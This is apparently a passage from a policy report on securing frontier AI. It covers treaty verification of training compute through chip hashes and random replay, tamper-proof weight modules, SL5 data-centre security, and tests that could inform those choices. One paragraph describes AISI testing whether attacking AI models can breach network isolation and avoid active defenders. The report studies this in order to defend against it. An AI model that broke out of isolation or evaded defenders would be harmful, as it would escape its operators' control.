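Foreign governments face a harder problem. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Each wants to check the other's data centres, but neither wants to show foreign inspectors its weights or research code.

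Nuclear experts working on a similar problem developed "information barriers", which measure the radiation from an object but show inspectors only whether it matches an agreed description. Inspectors can then confirm that the object is a warhead without learning its design.

In an AI version, each chip could periodically calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and sign it along with a record of the computing done. The site would give inspectors these records and a description of its training runs. Inspectors would pick a few short stretches of training at random, and the site would repeat them on equipment that both countries had checked. The equipment would report only whether the results matched. To hide a large run, a country would have to falsify the records of many chips or use undeclared chips.

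*AI Security Priorities* suggests that the tamper-proof modules proposed for storing weights could support verifiable promises about where a company deploys a model and who can access it. But each government would worry that the other had put a hidden flaw in the modules. The countries could build several identical modules together, then randomly choose some to inspect and others to use.

These methods would not find a secret data centre. To find one, inspectors would also need satellite images, chip sales records and electricity data. But a developer can prepare for inspections cheaply by leaving room for measuring equipment outside the most protected area, the Red Zone, with a one-way connection to the machines inside. Inspectors would then enter the Red Zone less often and need fewer of the specially vetted escorts that the SL5 draft requires.

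### Evidence that could change the choice

A confirmed theft by a state would strengthen the case for building towards SL5, especially if the thief got past working SL3 controls, because a phased plan would then look too slow. If the thief used an old password or an unguarded spare copy, enforcing the baseline would be the better response.

AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to test attacks that start both inside and outside the network. If the attacking models fail against good isolation, a government has more reason to start with familiar protections and add others later. If they succeed and can also avoid active defenders, the government should move its most sensitive models to isolated networks sooner. It would still need evidence of physical spying before spending heavily on shielding.

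The mock SL5 data centres that Thiergart's team is building could show how much SL5 security slows research, if researchers did the same work there and under ordinary rules. A 5 per cent slowdown would make early preparation much easier to justify, while a 50 per cent slowdown would favour a small inference site, or delaying SL5 until a model was clearly valuable enough to warrant it.

The choice between voluntary standards and binding terms depends more on how companies behave than on the present threat. Independent testers could try to steal dummy files from sites with and without binding security duties. If both kinds of site stopped the thefts equally often, binding terms would be harder to justify. If the sites without binding duties failed more often, the government would have good grounds to require the test in every lease. Evidence that developers had moved abroad to avoid security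 duties would count against binding terms, especially if their new sites were less secure.

The case for government ownership would weaken if intelligence agencies could quickly screen companies' staff and accredit their data halls. It would strengthen if the law prevented that help, or if companies accepted it but then refused to pause a valuable training run when inspectors found a serious weakness.
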